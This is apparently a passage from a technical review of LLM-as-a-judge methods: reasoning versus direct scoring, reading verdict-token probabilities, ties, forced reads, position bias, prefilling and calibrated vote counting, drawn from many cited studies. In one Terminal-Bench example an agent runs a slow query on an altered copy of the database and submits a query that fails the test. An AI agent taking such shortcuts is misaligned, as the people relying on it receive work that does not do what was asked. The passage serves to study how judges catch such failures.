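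The gains also didn't carry over well. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested JudgeLRM-7B alongside the model it was trained from. JudgeLRM-7B scored lower on both JudgeBench (55.8% against 57.7%) and RewardBench (76.3% against 78.8%). Training on GPT-4's opinions of chat responses had apparently taught it to judge them much as GPT-4 does, without making it better at spotting wrong answers.

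JudgePanel, developed at Amazon, is one attempt to do better. Several strong models first judge a pair independently, then discuss it if they disagree, and a final judge decides if they still disagree. Qian and colleagues kept about 8,500 of these discussions in which the verdict matched a human label, and trained Qwen3-14B to write the whole discussion by itself. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts and penalizes unhelpful discussion, most heavily when the speakers start with a correct majority and lose it during the discussion.

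The resulting judge scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, ahead of judges with 70 billion parameters, and 91.3% on RewardBench. The RewardBench score is less impressive than it looks because Jayarao and colleagues' untrained Qwen3-4B also gets about 91% with thinking on, if every item counts equally. Qian and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include an untrained Qwen3-14B, so it is hard to say how much the panel training added.

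Researchers have also tried to improve the reasoning directly. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that judges rewarded only for the right verdict didn't learn to judge reliably whether code is correct, and that also rewarding sound reasons made them more accurate. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained judges to write and run code while they evaluate. These judges beat ones that reason only in text by up to 7.7% on pairwise comparisons. Running the 200-round program is clearly better than tracing it by hand.

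Still, high accuracy on hard pairs may not require written reasoning. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested four "System-1" decision models, named after the psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking. They were right on 81 to 85% of JudgeBench's GPT-4o pairs and 74 to 78% of its Claude pairs, all above JudgePanel's overall score. If these models do decide without writing, as the name suggests, a model can be trained to recognise in a single pass many errors that a general-purpose model finds only by working through the answer. A single pass would still be limited on long chains of dependent steps, but fewer benchmark items may involve such chains than one might think.

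### Why both sets of results can hold

Wang and colleagues found that explanations usually made individual scores worse, while Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking made pairwise choices much better. These findings are compatible because the experiments used different kinds of reasoning, questions and verdicts.

Wang and colleagues' judges wrote only a few sentences, while Qwen3 had learned to reason at length. In its training, a careless remark leads to a wrong result and no reward. A longer text also gives a judge room to do the calculation and correct a mistaken first impression.

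Long reasoning can help with individual scores too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models score responses to general instructions from 0 to 9 and measured their agreement with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Before further training, the Qwen3 models generally agreed with it more when they reasoned first, except for the 1.7B model, which often skipped the reasoning even with thinking mode on. Part of the agreement may reflect that the larger model also reasons before it scores. After the Qwen3 models were trained on the larger model's judgments, the difference between reasoning and direct scoring became much smaller, so a direct judge can learn much of what reasoning provides for general instructions.

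Reasoning can help a judge only if there is something to work out. If two replies to a request for travel tips are both decent, no calculation will settle which one people prefer. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B gained only one point on ordinary chat, and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with AlpacaEval's annotators about equally often with and without an explanation. On code, Qwen3-4B gained 19 points, and Zhang and colleagues likewise found the largest gains in reasoning-heavy subjects. SLMJury adds that even a fully checkable task leaves the judge nothing to work out if the prompt already contains the answer.

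The third difference is between choosing and scoring. A pairwise judge has to pick one response, so any improvement in its reasoning shows up in its accuracy. A judge that scores responses separately can reason well and still give both a 4. Suppose that direct expected scores never tie and pick the right response 70% of the time. With reasoning, the judge is right on 85% of the pairs it separates, but 40% of pairs tie and count as half right. Its accuracy is then 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 50% = 71%, only one point higher than with direct scores. Wang and colleagues got better results with explanations in pairwise ranking, which fits this account.

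Laddha and colleagues' tests of scores from 1 to 5 show that results also depend heavily on what the judge's scores are compared with. Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning share a base model, but only the second always reasons at length. On news summaries, Phi-4's scores correlated slightly better with human ratings (Spearman 0.52 against 0.48). On MT-Bench conversations, Phi-4-Reasoning did much better (0.57 against 0.21). But there, both judges' scores were compared with those of two large models, one of them gpt-oss-120b, so this result may again favour judges that reason as the larger models do.

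Ties matter most when a judge's scores are used to train another model. GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses to the same question, so two responses with the same score provide no signal for preferring one over the other. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures the rate of ties in a judge's rewards separately from the accuracy of its judgments.

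## The case for reasoning first and then reading probabilities

An evaluator who lets the judge reason first can still get a graded score. The evaluator can read the probabilities of the verdict token at the end of the reasoning chain, or sample several chains and use the share that approve the answer, so that approval in seven chains out of ten gives a score of 0.7.

Both methods estimate the same quantity, which is the probability of a verdict averaged over all the chains the judge might write:

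p(verdict) = sum over chains of p(chain) × p(verdict after that chain)

A single chain supplies only one term of this sum, so its probabilities tend to understate the judge's uncertainty. If nearly every chain ends with a probability close to 0 or 1, averaging the probabilities gives almost the same result as counting verdicts, and the benefit comes from sampling several chains. If the chains leave the verdict partly open, the probabilities add information that a count of a few verdicts would miss.

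### Averaging the probability of Yes

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues trained small Gemma models, Google's open-weight family, to check solutions to mathematics problems and word puzzles. The simpler version reads a problem and a solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Its score is the probability of Yes:

direct score = p(Yes | problem, solution, question)

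The other version checks the solution step by step before it answers. The evaluator samples K chains, reads the probability of Yes at the end of each, and takes the average:

reasoned score = (1/K) × sum over the K chains of p(Yes | problem, solution, chain, question)

Zhang and colleagues use 32 chains by default. They call this majority voting, although the formula averages probabilities and doesn't count votes.

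For grade-school mathematics, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the reasoning chains used in training. The researchers gave it a reference solution and kept only chains that ended in the right verdict. The reference solution matters because a careless chain has an even chance of ending in the right Yes or No, so filtering by verdict alone lets through a lot of bad reasoning.

The main result comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reasoning verifier picked one. The share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. This is much larger than the gain from reasoning alone, because it includes the benefit of having several solutions to choose from. A fairer comparison is with a conventional verifier, which outputs only a number. On college mathematics questions, the share solved was 53.0% when the conventional verifier picked the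 solutions and 56.1% when the reasoning verifier did. The direct version, which gives a verdict without reasoning first, did about as well as the conventional verifier or slightly better.

Averaging over two chains was enough to beat a single greedy chain. Some examples in the paper suggest that the average was very close to the fraction of chains that judged the solution correct. In one, a solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and concludes that a songwriter spent 12% of her time editing (the right answer is 20%). The conventional verifier gave this solution 0.84. The average over the reasoning chains was 0.2498, and 8 votes out of 32 would be 0.25. Another wrong solution scored 0.438, where 14 votes out of 32 would be 0.4375, and a third scored 0.0015, or practically no votes. These are the scores one would expect if almost every chain ended near certainty and the gradations came from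 disagreement between chains.

### Two scores out of 20

A Yes or No is easy to settle in writing. A score on a long scale is harder, since a paragraph of analysis may make clear that an attempt is good without determining whether it deserves 16 or 17. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) made use of this in a method for judging AI agents, which they announced in a blog post in April and described fully in July in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. It works as follows:

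1. The prompt gives the judge a task, the records of two attempts at it and a criterion. It asks for a careful analysis of each attempt and then a score for each from 1 to 20.
2. The judge writes the scores as letters. A number such as 17 can take two tokens, but a letter takes one, so all 20 scores compete at the same position.
3. The evaluator reads the probabilities of up to 20 letters at each score position and calculates the two expected scores.
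4. The evaluator repeats this K times for each of C criteria and averages the results.

score of an attempt = (1 / (C × K)) × sum over criteria and repeats of the expected score

For coding agents, the three criteria are whether the attempt meets every requirement, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs show no signs of failure. As the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the correct attempt in 75.2 to 76.4% of pairs using any one criterion, and in 78.3% using all three together.

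To choose among more than two attempts, the method rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and turns each gap into a preference:

p(i is better than j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of i − score of j)))

The gap can't exceed 1, so this probability lies between 0.27 and 0.73. It works for ranking attempts but doesn't measure the judge's confidence.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents do by typing commands, GPT-5.5 succeeded 83.1% of the time with one attempt. When the judge picked from five attempts, success rose to 86.5%. Always picking the best attempt would have raised it to 92.1%. With so few tasks, the judge's gain amounts to about three more tasks solved, out of a possible eight. The April post reports a similar rise for Claude Opus 4.6, from 81.8% to 86.4%.

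These results show that the judge is useful for selection, but not how much the probabilities contribute. The argument for reading the probabilities begins with the 27% of Terminal-Bench pairs that tied when the judge reported only its most likely score.

The pair of attempts that the judge scored 100 times is an extreme case. The task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs directly. The other gave up waiting, ran the original query on an altered copy of the database, and submitted a query that failed the test. The problem appeared in the judge's reasoning, but only in mild terms such as "slightly cleaner". On a 5-point scale, the most likely score was higher for the correct attempt in 12 runs and the same for both attempts in the other 88.

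The expected scores were right in 69 runs on this shorter scale and in 77 on the 20-point scale. If they agreed with the 12 verdicts that were already correct, they broke 65% of the ties correctly on the shorter scale and 74% on the 20-point scale. The probabilities contained useful information here, even after the judge had reasoned.

Repeating the evaluation would also have worked. The most likely scores never favoured the wrong attempt, so a single untied run among several gives the correct attempt the higher average score. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one untied run in 16 is 1 − 0.88¹⁶, or 87%. That is better than reading the probabilities once, but it takes 16 times as many runs.

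### How much of the gain is broken ties

Across all the Terminal-Bench pairs, a single expected score on the 20-point scale was right 74.7% of the time, and the average of 16 was right 77.5%. The discrete judge needed 16 repeats to match one expected score. In another comparison, apparently with 16 repeats throughout, accuracy was 73.1% using only the most likely score token and 77.5% using 20 tokens. On these figures, reading the full distribution adds 4.4 points and repetition adds 2.8.

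However, the accuracy measure counts a pair as correct only if the correct attempt scores strictly higher, so every tie counts as an error, even though random guessing would get about half of them right. The discrete judge still tied on 5.5% of pairs after 16 repeats. If its accuracy was then about 74.7%, giving ties half credit raises it to about 77.5%, the same accuracy as the expected score achieves with 16 repeats.

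*LLM-as-a-Verifier* also measures how far apart the scores are by dividing the correct attempt's average lead by the standard deviation of that lead. The ratio rises only from 0.775 to 0.799 as the number of score tokens goes from 1 to 20. If the leads followed a normal distribution, that increase would improve accuracy by less than one percentage point.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* also tests a stronger model, GPT-5.5. Because GPT-5.5 doesn't return probabilities, the test has two stages. First, GPT-5.5 analyses the two attempts and scores each from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash then receives the task, both attempts and GPT-5.5's analysis, and the evaluator reads Gemini's probabilities at the score positions. The table gives percentages for Terminal-Bench pairs, with a column added for half credit.

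| Repeats | GPT-5.5's written scores | Ties | Written scores, ties as half | Gemini's expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 10.9 | 80.4 | 80.1 |
| 4 | 77.6 | 7.0 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| 16 | 79.1 | 5.0 | 81.6 | 81.2 |

The workaround appears to add 5.2 points with one run, but it adds nothing when ties get half credit. Either Gemini's probabilities broke the ties no better than chance, or they did better than chance but the gain was offset by errors on pairs that GPT-5.5 had already judged correctly. The probabilities also come from Gemini, so they measure how it interprets the analysis and are weak evidence of GPT-5.5's confidence.

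The analysis made a clearer difference. Gemini alone judged 74.7% of these pairs correctly in one run, compared with 80.1% when the prompt included GPT-5.5's analysis. The readout was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from better reasoning.

The largest reported gain came when Qwen 3.6 35B judged from videos which of two robots had made more progress. The discrete judge was right on 70.8% of pairs. Using one expected score raised accuracy to 81.5%, and averaging eight raised it to 87.4%. The probabilities seem to add more here than the repetition, but a tie rate of 21% in the discrete judge would be enough to explain the gain from probabilities.

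Replacing a graded score with a coin toss adds noise when the score is a training reward. With GRPO, a model normally learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* added a reward for the quality of the reasoning in each answer, and Qwen3-8B reached the same accuracy on mathematics problems in about 10% fewer training steps. The baseline used no judge, so a judge with written scores might have produced some of the same reduction.

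### Counting every vote, including ties

Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) use only the number of reasoning chains that end in A, in B and in a tie, without token probabilities (*Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, published at ICML 2026). They found that weighting votes by probability added little, which is consistent with the peaked distributions that Wang and colleagues observed after reasoning.

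A majority vote discards some of this information because it treats a 5 to 4 result the same as a 9 to 0 result. It also accepts the judge's ties as given, although their frequency depends heavily on the prompt. Across three wordings of the same request, Gemini 2.5 Flash declared ties on between 12% and 38% of translation pairs.

Dadkhahi and colleagues instead learn from labeled examples what a pattern of votes means. They sample half of the votes in each presentation order and calculate two numbers:

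margin = ½ × log((votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1))

tie evidence = log((votes for a tie + 1) / (all votes + 1))

These determine a weight for each outcome:

weight of A = exp(β × margin)

weight of B = exp(−β × margin)

weight of a tie = exp(η + γ × tie evidence)

Dividing each weight by the sum of the three gives probabilities. The values of β, η and γ come from the labeled examples, about 5% of each dataset. β controls how much a lead in votes counts, η how common ties are in general, and γ how much the judge's own tie votes count. The error measure treats choosing A when B is better as twice as bad as a mistake involving a tie. The best decision under this measure is to pick A or B if its probability is above one half, and otherwise to call a tie.

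Suppose 12 chains give 7 votes for A, 3 for B and 2 for a tie. A majority vote picks A. With the average parameters that Dadkhahi and colleagues report for a test of instruction following, the probability of a tie is 75%, so the method's verdict is a tie. With their average parameters for Chinese-to-English translation, A has a probability of 59% and wins. The verdicts differ because ties are much more common in the instruction data.

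The table shows accuracy in per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash with 12 votes on six of the eight tasks. The last column gives the share of pairs labeled as ties, which is also the accuracy of a method that always answers "tie".

| Task | Majority vote | Calibrated votes | Always "tie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 42.4 | 56.6 | 53.3 |
| Mathematics | 63.5 | 72.3 | 49.8 |
| Instruction following | 53.0 | 60.5 | 50.0 |
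| Safety | 63.0 | 72.3 | 49.8 |
| Chinese-to-English translation | 53.9 | 60.7 | 18.3 |
| English-to-German translation | 46.7 | 51.6 | 23.7 |

Over all eight tasks, the calibrated method averages 67.3% and majority voting 58.7%. Going from 4 votes to 12 raised the calibrated method's average by 2.4 points and lowered majority voting's by 0.6. Very little of the difference therefore comes from repetition alone. Most of it was already present with 4 votes and came from the way the calibrated method interprets them. Weighting each vote by the probability of the text the judge wrote gave 58.1% with 12 votes, slightly worse than a plain count.

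The comparison favours the calibrated method because the majority vote had no labeled examples to learn from. On factuality, the majority vote returned a tie in about 6% of cases, although 53% of the labels were ties. Always answering "tie" would have scored 11 points above the majority vote and within 4 points of the calibrated method. A majority vote with a tie threshold set on the same labeled examples would be a stronger baseline.

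The labels in the first four rows, from RewardBench 2, are also somewhat artificial. A pair counts as a tie if both responses are acceptable or both are not. One wrong answer can still be worse than another, but a judge that prefers the less bad one loses credit. The calibrated method can learn this convention from the examples.

The translation results, which show gains of 5 to 7 points, are better evidence because their labels come from human raters and include far fewer ties. On the Chinese-to-English data, Dadkhahi and colleagues also compared the judge with each of eight human raters, using the other raters' majority opinion as the right answer. With 2 votes, the calibrated judge was more accurate than four of the raters, and with 12 votes it was more accurate than seven.

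The method needs few labels. Its error fell little after 60 to 80 examples, and 20 were enough to beat majority voting on the two tasks that Dadkhahi and colleagues show in detail. But the labels have to come from a similar task, because parameters learned on translation usually worked poorly on RewardBench 2, and vice versa.

### Asking the judge to compare tied responses

A judge's probabilities can be less useful than its plain verdicts when an evaluator combines many comparisons into a ranking. *Who can we trust?* (2026) ranks news summaries with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each summary a strength and predicts the result of a comparison from the difference in strength. For individual judges, plain verdicts often produced rankings at least as close to the human ones as probabilities did. For DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, the average Spearman correlation was 0.36 with verdicts and 0.33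 with probabilities. The paper attributes this to inconsistency, since a judge may prefer A to B and B to C, yet C to A. No single set of strengths fits the probabilities from such a judge, and using their exact values can carry the contradictions into the ranking.

Comparing two responses directly can also break ties, without probabilities or repeated sampling. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses separately, and 67% of pairs tied even on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then saw both responses together and could answer A, B or tie. On 3,662 pairs that had tied although one response was better, it chose a side 97.9% of the time and was right on 78.5%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

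## Whether the token that is read is the verdict

Reading the probabilities at one position works only if the judge would output its verdict there. If its reply would have started with "Let me compare the two responses", comparing the probabilities of A and B at that position still returns one of them.

Take two judges whose prompt asks for A or B. One is ready to answer and the other is about to reason.

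| Next token | Judge ready to answer | Judge about to reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.690 | 0.0207 |
| B | 0.310 | 0.0093 |
| Let | 0 | 0.80 |
| All other tokens | 0 | 0.17 |
| p(A) from a forced read | 0.69 | 0.69 |

For the judge about to reason, A and B together hold 3% of the probability. Dividing by that total gives 0.0207 / 0.03 = 0.69, which hides how low the total is, the only sign that anything is wrong. Recording the total as well would reveal the problem, since it is 0.03 for this judge and 1.00 for the other.

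### Right label, wrong position

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a case in which the prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question with options A to D, then asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right. The scoring program compared only the numbers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 at the start of the reply. But the models began by answering the quoted question, so the program was comparing numbers where the models were about to write a letter. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. Starting the reply with a fixed opening that led up to the forecast raised the AUROC to 0.62. So the models could predict the readers' success slightly, which the original scoring had not detected.

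Checking the total probability doesn't catch every error of this kind. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B to score responses from 0 to 100. This judge writes a score one digit at a time, so a single-token read of 85 returns 8, with almost all of the probability on permitted scores. Every response would have fallen below the study's minimum for coherence, without any error message. The researchers noticed this in a trial run and had the judge write out the whole score.

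Labels of several tokens also cause problems in constrained decoding, which rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens at every step. *AdapTrack* (2025) shows that this changes the relative probabilities of whole answers. Suppose the permitted verdicts are "Correct" and "Not correct". The judge gives "Correct" a probability of 0.3 and "Not" a probability of 0.6, because a likely output is "Not only is the answer right, ...". After "Not", it gives "correct" a probability of only 0.05. Without the constraint, the probability of "Correct" is 0.3 and that of "Not correct" is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Constrained decoding rescales the first step to one third and two thirds, then forces "correct" to follow "Not", so "Not correct" goes from a tenth as likely as "Correct" to twice as likely.

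Researchers using multiple-choice tests ran into these problems before people building judges did. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first token heavily misrepresented what instruction-tuned models went on to write, especially on sensitive topics, where a model may be about to refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more robust to prompt changes than first-token answers, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens already matched its text.

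*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the first token can mislead. The model may start with something other than an option, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a valid letter that isn't meant as an answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Llama-3.1-8B would have started with a valid letter on only 9.5% of questions. Yet a forced read of the same model was right on 63.1% of all the questions, far more than guessing would achieve. So a token the model would not have written can still indicate its answer.

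### Five judges, read both ways

Villuri and colleagues tested whether this also holds for judges. They used three sizes of Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on JudgeBench and LLMBar. The labels were X and Y, A and B, or 1 and 2, and they tested ten combinations of judge, benchmark and labels. Every prompt asked for a single character, and every pair appeared in both orders.

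For each order they took both a forced read and a generated verdict. For the generated verdict, the judge wrote a response and a program searched it for an explicit decision such as "the answer is X". If the program found none, the judge tried again with 1,500 tokens.

The compliance rate is the share of pairs for which a verdict token was the most likely token in the whole vocabulary in both orders. The table gives this rate as a percentage for eight of the ten combinations, along with two flip rates, which measure the share of pairs whose verdict flipped when the order changed. The flip rate in the last column uses the generated verdict only where the judge would not have started with a verdict token, so the two flip rates must be equal when compliance is 100%.

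| Judge | Benchmark | Labels | Compliance | Flips, forced read | Flips, generating where needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LLMBar | X/Y | 100.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 99.8 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | JudgeBench | X/Y | 97.1 | 54.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 88.5 | 65.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 1/2 | 67.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 66.3 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
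| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | A/B | 66.1 | 84.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 50.6 | 73.1 | 51.1 |

Compliance is hard to predict. Qwen3-8B answered immediately on every LLMBar pair but on only half of the JudgeBench pairs, which are technical questions suited to step-by-step work. Changing the answer labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised its compliance by 17 points. Compliance didn't rise steadily with model size, as the 4B model complied most and the 8B model least. Llama-3.1-8B complied almost perfectly here, despite its 9.5% on MMLU. Anyone using a judge therefore has to measure compliance for that exact judge, prompt and task, which takes one forward pass per presentation and no ground-truth labels.

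High compliance means only that the token is a verdict. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always gave a verdict, but its verdicts flipped on 58% of pairs, more than the 50% expected from random choice.

### What the forced read returns when the judge has not answered

The five Qwen3 runs on JudgeBench produced 924 non-compliant pairs. On these, the forced read flipped 89.7% of the time and the generated verdict 47.5%, a difference of 42 points (95% interval 37 to 47). All five runs used the same 620 pairs, so many pairs are counted more than once, but the forced read flipped more often in every run.

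With two labels and no ties, a verdict flips exactly when the judge picks the same position in both orders. Under the forced read, the judge did this on 829 of the 924 pairs, and on 827 of those it picked the first position. One plausible reason is that an analysis usually discusses the first response first. If the judge is about to write "Response X begins by ...", the first response's label may be more likely to fill in the X simply because the judge will discuss that response first.

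The forced read worked well on MMLU despite low compliance, probably because Llama-3.1-8B could answer many of the exam questions immediately and just tended to introduce the answer with a sentence. On JudgeBench, Qwen3 probably still had to work through the comparison, so its probabilities for the two labels had little to do with which response was better.

The two readouts were much closer in accuracy. Their accuracy was identical in four of the ten combinations, differed by less than a point in three more, and never differed by more than 6.7 points. Flips can change a lot while accuracy hardly moves. A judge that always picks the first response is right in one order and wrong in the other, so over 100 pairs it gets 100 of 200 verdicts right and flips on all 100 pairs. A judge that picks at random also gets about 100 verdicts right, but flips on only about 50 pairs. Qwen3's written verdicts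 on the non-compliant pairs were close to random, so replacing them with "always the first" lowered accuracy only slightly.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that the forced read misleads people who audit a judge for position bias more than people who use its verdicts. That conclusion holds for these judges with thinking mode off. Jayarao and colleagues' results suggest that, with thinking mode on, Qwen3 can often reach the right answer by reasoning. A judge that can do this would lose accuracy if a forced read cut its reasoning off.

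### Judges that change their answer

A judge can also start with a verdict token and then argue for the other response. Villuri and colleagues compared the first token with the final written verdict on 300 compliant pairs per judge. Among the replies with a clear final verdict, the two differed in 5.5% for Qwen3-4B, 5.4% for Phi-3.5-mini, 2.8% for Qwen3-8B and none for Llama-3.1-8B. In a typical mismatch, the reply opens with X, discusses both responses and ends by preferring Response Y.

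This can't be detected from the compliance rate, as Phi-3.5-mini complied on 97% of pairs. It is less clear that the first token is the wrong one to read in such cases, because the judge gave an immediate verdict and then a considered one, and Villuri and colleagues don't report which was right more often.

### Evidence that the problem can be small

The large effect comes entirely from Qwen3. Phi-3.5-mini had only 18 non-compliant pairs and Llama-3.1-8B had one, too few to analyse. All five judges have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Villuri and colleagues found no published measurement of position bias that relied on a forced read, so their result is a warning about what such a measurement would show.

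*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that forced and generated verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini matched on 97% of judgments on RewardBench 2. Switching between the two kinds of verdict changed each judge's accuracy by at most one point, and the difference in agreement between positions by at most 1.5 points. The verdicts matched most often in pairwise judging, at 98.3 to 99.3%. When the judges scored each response from 1 to 5, they matched on 92.0 to 97.7%, perhaps because the forced verdicts compared expected scores and the generated verdicts compared whole numbers.

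They also checked the total probability of the permitted tokens, which fell below their threshold in only 6 of 21,510 judgments. But the threshold was only 0.001, so the judge in the first table of this section, with 3% of its probability on A and B, would have passed easily. The 97% agreement is better evidence that these judges were about to answer, perhaps because none of them has a thinking mode like Qwen3's.

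### Making the judge answer at once

One remedy is to write the start of the judge's reply. Cappelletti and colleagues inserted "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the next token. Llama-3.1-8B then began with a valid letter on 99.3% of MMLU questions, up from 9.5%, and the accuracy of the forced read rose from 63.1% to 68.4%. Across 14 multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B. Asking in the prompt for only a letter helped less reliably.

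This technique, called prefilling, doesn't always work either. Even with prefilling, Phi-4 would have started its answer with a valid letter on only 41% of MMLU questions, and Mistral-Nemo-12B on 62%. An evaluator who prefills should check again how often the model starts with a valid letter.

A prefilled opening also can't supply an answer that the model has yet to work out. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can answer without visible reasoning. They gave three types of question to six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with thinking mode off or at its lowest setting. GPT-5.5 then labeled whether the text around the answer in each reply contained a reasoning step. Five human annotators agreed with its labels on 98.8% of 600 sampled replies.

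The table shows percentages. For all six models, the middle column compares thinking mode off with and without an instruction to answer "without any reasoning". The last column gives accuracy for DeepSeek and three Qwen3 models, first with thinking mode off, then with the instruction, and finally with a prefilled "The answer is" and an open answer box in place of the instruction.

| Question type | Replies with visible reasoning | Accuracy |
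|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2 → 0.1 | 83.9 → 83.9 → 74.7 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 → 5.4 | 77.7 → 72.7 → 59.9 |
| Open-ended | 99.7 → 62.0 | 83.8 → 71.6 → 32.8 |

Switching off thinking mode did little to stop models from reasoning on open-ended questions, and most replies still contained reasoning even when the models were told directly not to. When the models did stop, they often got more questions wrong. Some of the accuracy lost with prefilling was due to formatting, since only the first answer box counted and models sometimes left it empty or unclosed.

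Cappelletti and colleagues found that prefilling raises accuracy compared with a forced read that takes the token from the wrong position. Lei and colleagues found that it lowers accuracy compared with letting the model write until it has an answer.

The subject of the question also affects whether a model answers with a bare letter. On MMLU, Qwen3-32B did so for 95.5% of humanities questions but only 36.4% of science and mathematics questions, although both had four options. Similarly, Qwen3-8B as a judge complied fully on LLMBar but only about half the time on JudgeBench.

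Lei and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B the same mathematics questions in different forms. The model gave a bare answer to 10.5% of the questions when they were multiple choice, to 62.5% when it was asked whether a proposed answer was correct, and to none when it had to produce the answer itself. A judge's verdict may therefore be easier to read from the first token when the judge checks one solution than when it chooses among several.

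An answer format that is easier to read isn't necessarily more reliable. The model's accuracy was 78.9% in the yes-or-no form and 77.8% as multiple choice. Relative to guessing, it did worse in the yes-or-no form, because guessing is right about half the time on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions and at most a quarter of the time with four or more options. None of these experiments had models judge other models' responses, so they show how readily models answer without reasoning, but the exact rates may not carry over to judges.

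### Generating only when the judge does not answer

An evaluator can also accept that some verdicts need writing. Villuri and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Run the prompt once and find the most likely next token in the whole vocabulary.
2. If it is a verdict token, take it as the verdict.
3. Otherwise, let the judge write and take the verdict from its text.

Across all ten combinations, the judges had to generate text for only 1,678 of 11,596 presentations, a reduction of 85.5%. The reduction was 100% for judges that always started with a verdict token and 58.9% for the least compliant judge. The number of generations is only a rough guide to computation, because a judge that follows the request for one character would have stopped after that character anyway.

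The procedure keeps the first token even when the judge would later have changed its answer, so it can differ from full generation on up to 5.5% of compliant pairs. It also depends on the judge reaching a verdict when it writes out a response. The second attempt, with a limit of 1,500 tokens, produced a verdict in 95% of the unresolved cases for Qwen3-8B but only 54% for Qwen3-1.7B, which often reached the limit first.

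The first step doesn't require access to probabilities. With greedy decoding, the first token the model writes is the most likely one, so an evaluator can measure compliance on any interface that allows greedy decoding and shows the start of the reply.

### When the reasoning has already settled the verdict

If the judge reasons first and the evaluator reads the token that follows, that token is the verdict, but its probability may be a poor measure of how close the decision was.

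Xu (2026) ran into this in *Cherry-pick Override* while studying judges that check factual claims against evidence. The judge could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. Judges often chose "supports" or "refutes" when the dataset's label was "conflicting", and Xu wanted to know whether "conflicting" had been a close second. Comparing the probability of each verdict at the moment of decision seemed a natural way to check.

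In the first attempt, the judge had to answer with a single letter. The most likely alternatives to that letter were punctuation and fragments of text. The other three verdict letters had log probabilities between −24 and −30, or probabilities of at most about 4 in 100 billion. The judge's letter was also not always the first token of its reply.

The second attempt used the original prompt, in which the judge, gpt-oss-120b, fills in a reasoning field and then a verdict field. Xu took the probabilities at the token where the verdict began, so that the alternatives were the other verdicts. Across 279 replies, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In the 57 replies that gave a direction although the label was "conflicting", the word "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely tokens. Xu's explanation is that the judge had already reached its verdict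 in the reasoning field, and the verdict token only copied it.

The 0.99998 is a poor measure of certainty. Xu also ran the same model on another provider's servers, with the same prompts and greedy decoding, and the two runs gave different verdicts in 22% of cases. If the token's probability had measured how likely the model was to reach that verdict at all, the runs should very rarely have disagreed. Small differences between the servers may have been enough to change the reasoning.

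Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found the same concentration with GPT-4.1-mini in *VERDI*. When the model wrote a structured analysis before its verdict, the verdict token had a probability above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases on public fact-checking tasks. The 20-point scores in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, by contrast, kept some of their spread after the analysis.

A forced read does little harm at this position, because blocking all other words changes almost nothing if the verdict already has 99.9% of the probability. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that constraining the final answer after a reasoning chain generally improves it, because this removes invalid answers and moves their probability to valid ones. That argument assumes the reasoning is already written, so it doesn't support constraining the first token of a judge that hasn't reasoned yet.

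Commercial interfaces often still do not return these probabilities. Qi and colleagues report that in March 2026 Anthropic's interface returned none for any Claude model, and OpenAI's omitted them whenever a reasoning model had its reasoning switched on.

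## Which readout gives trustworthy confidence

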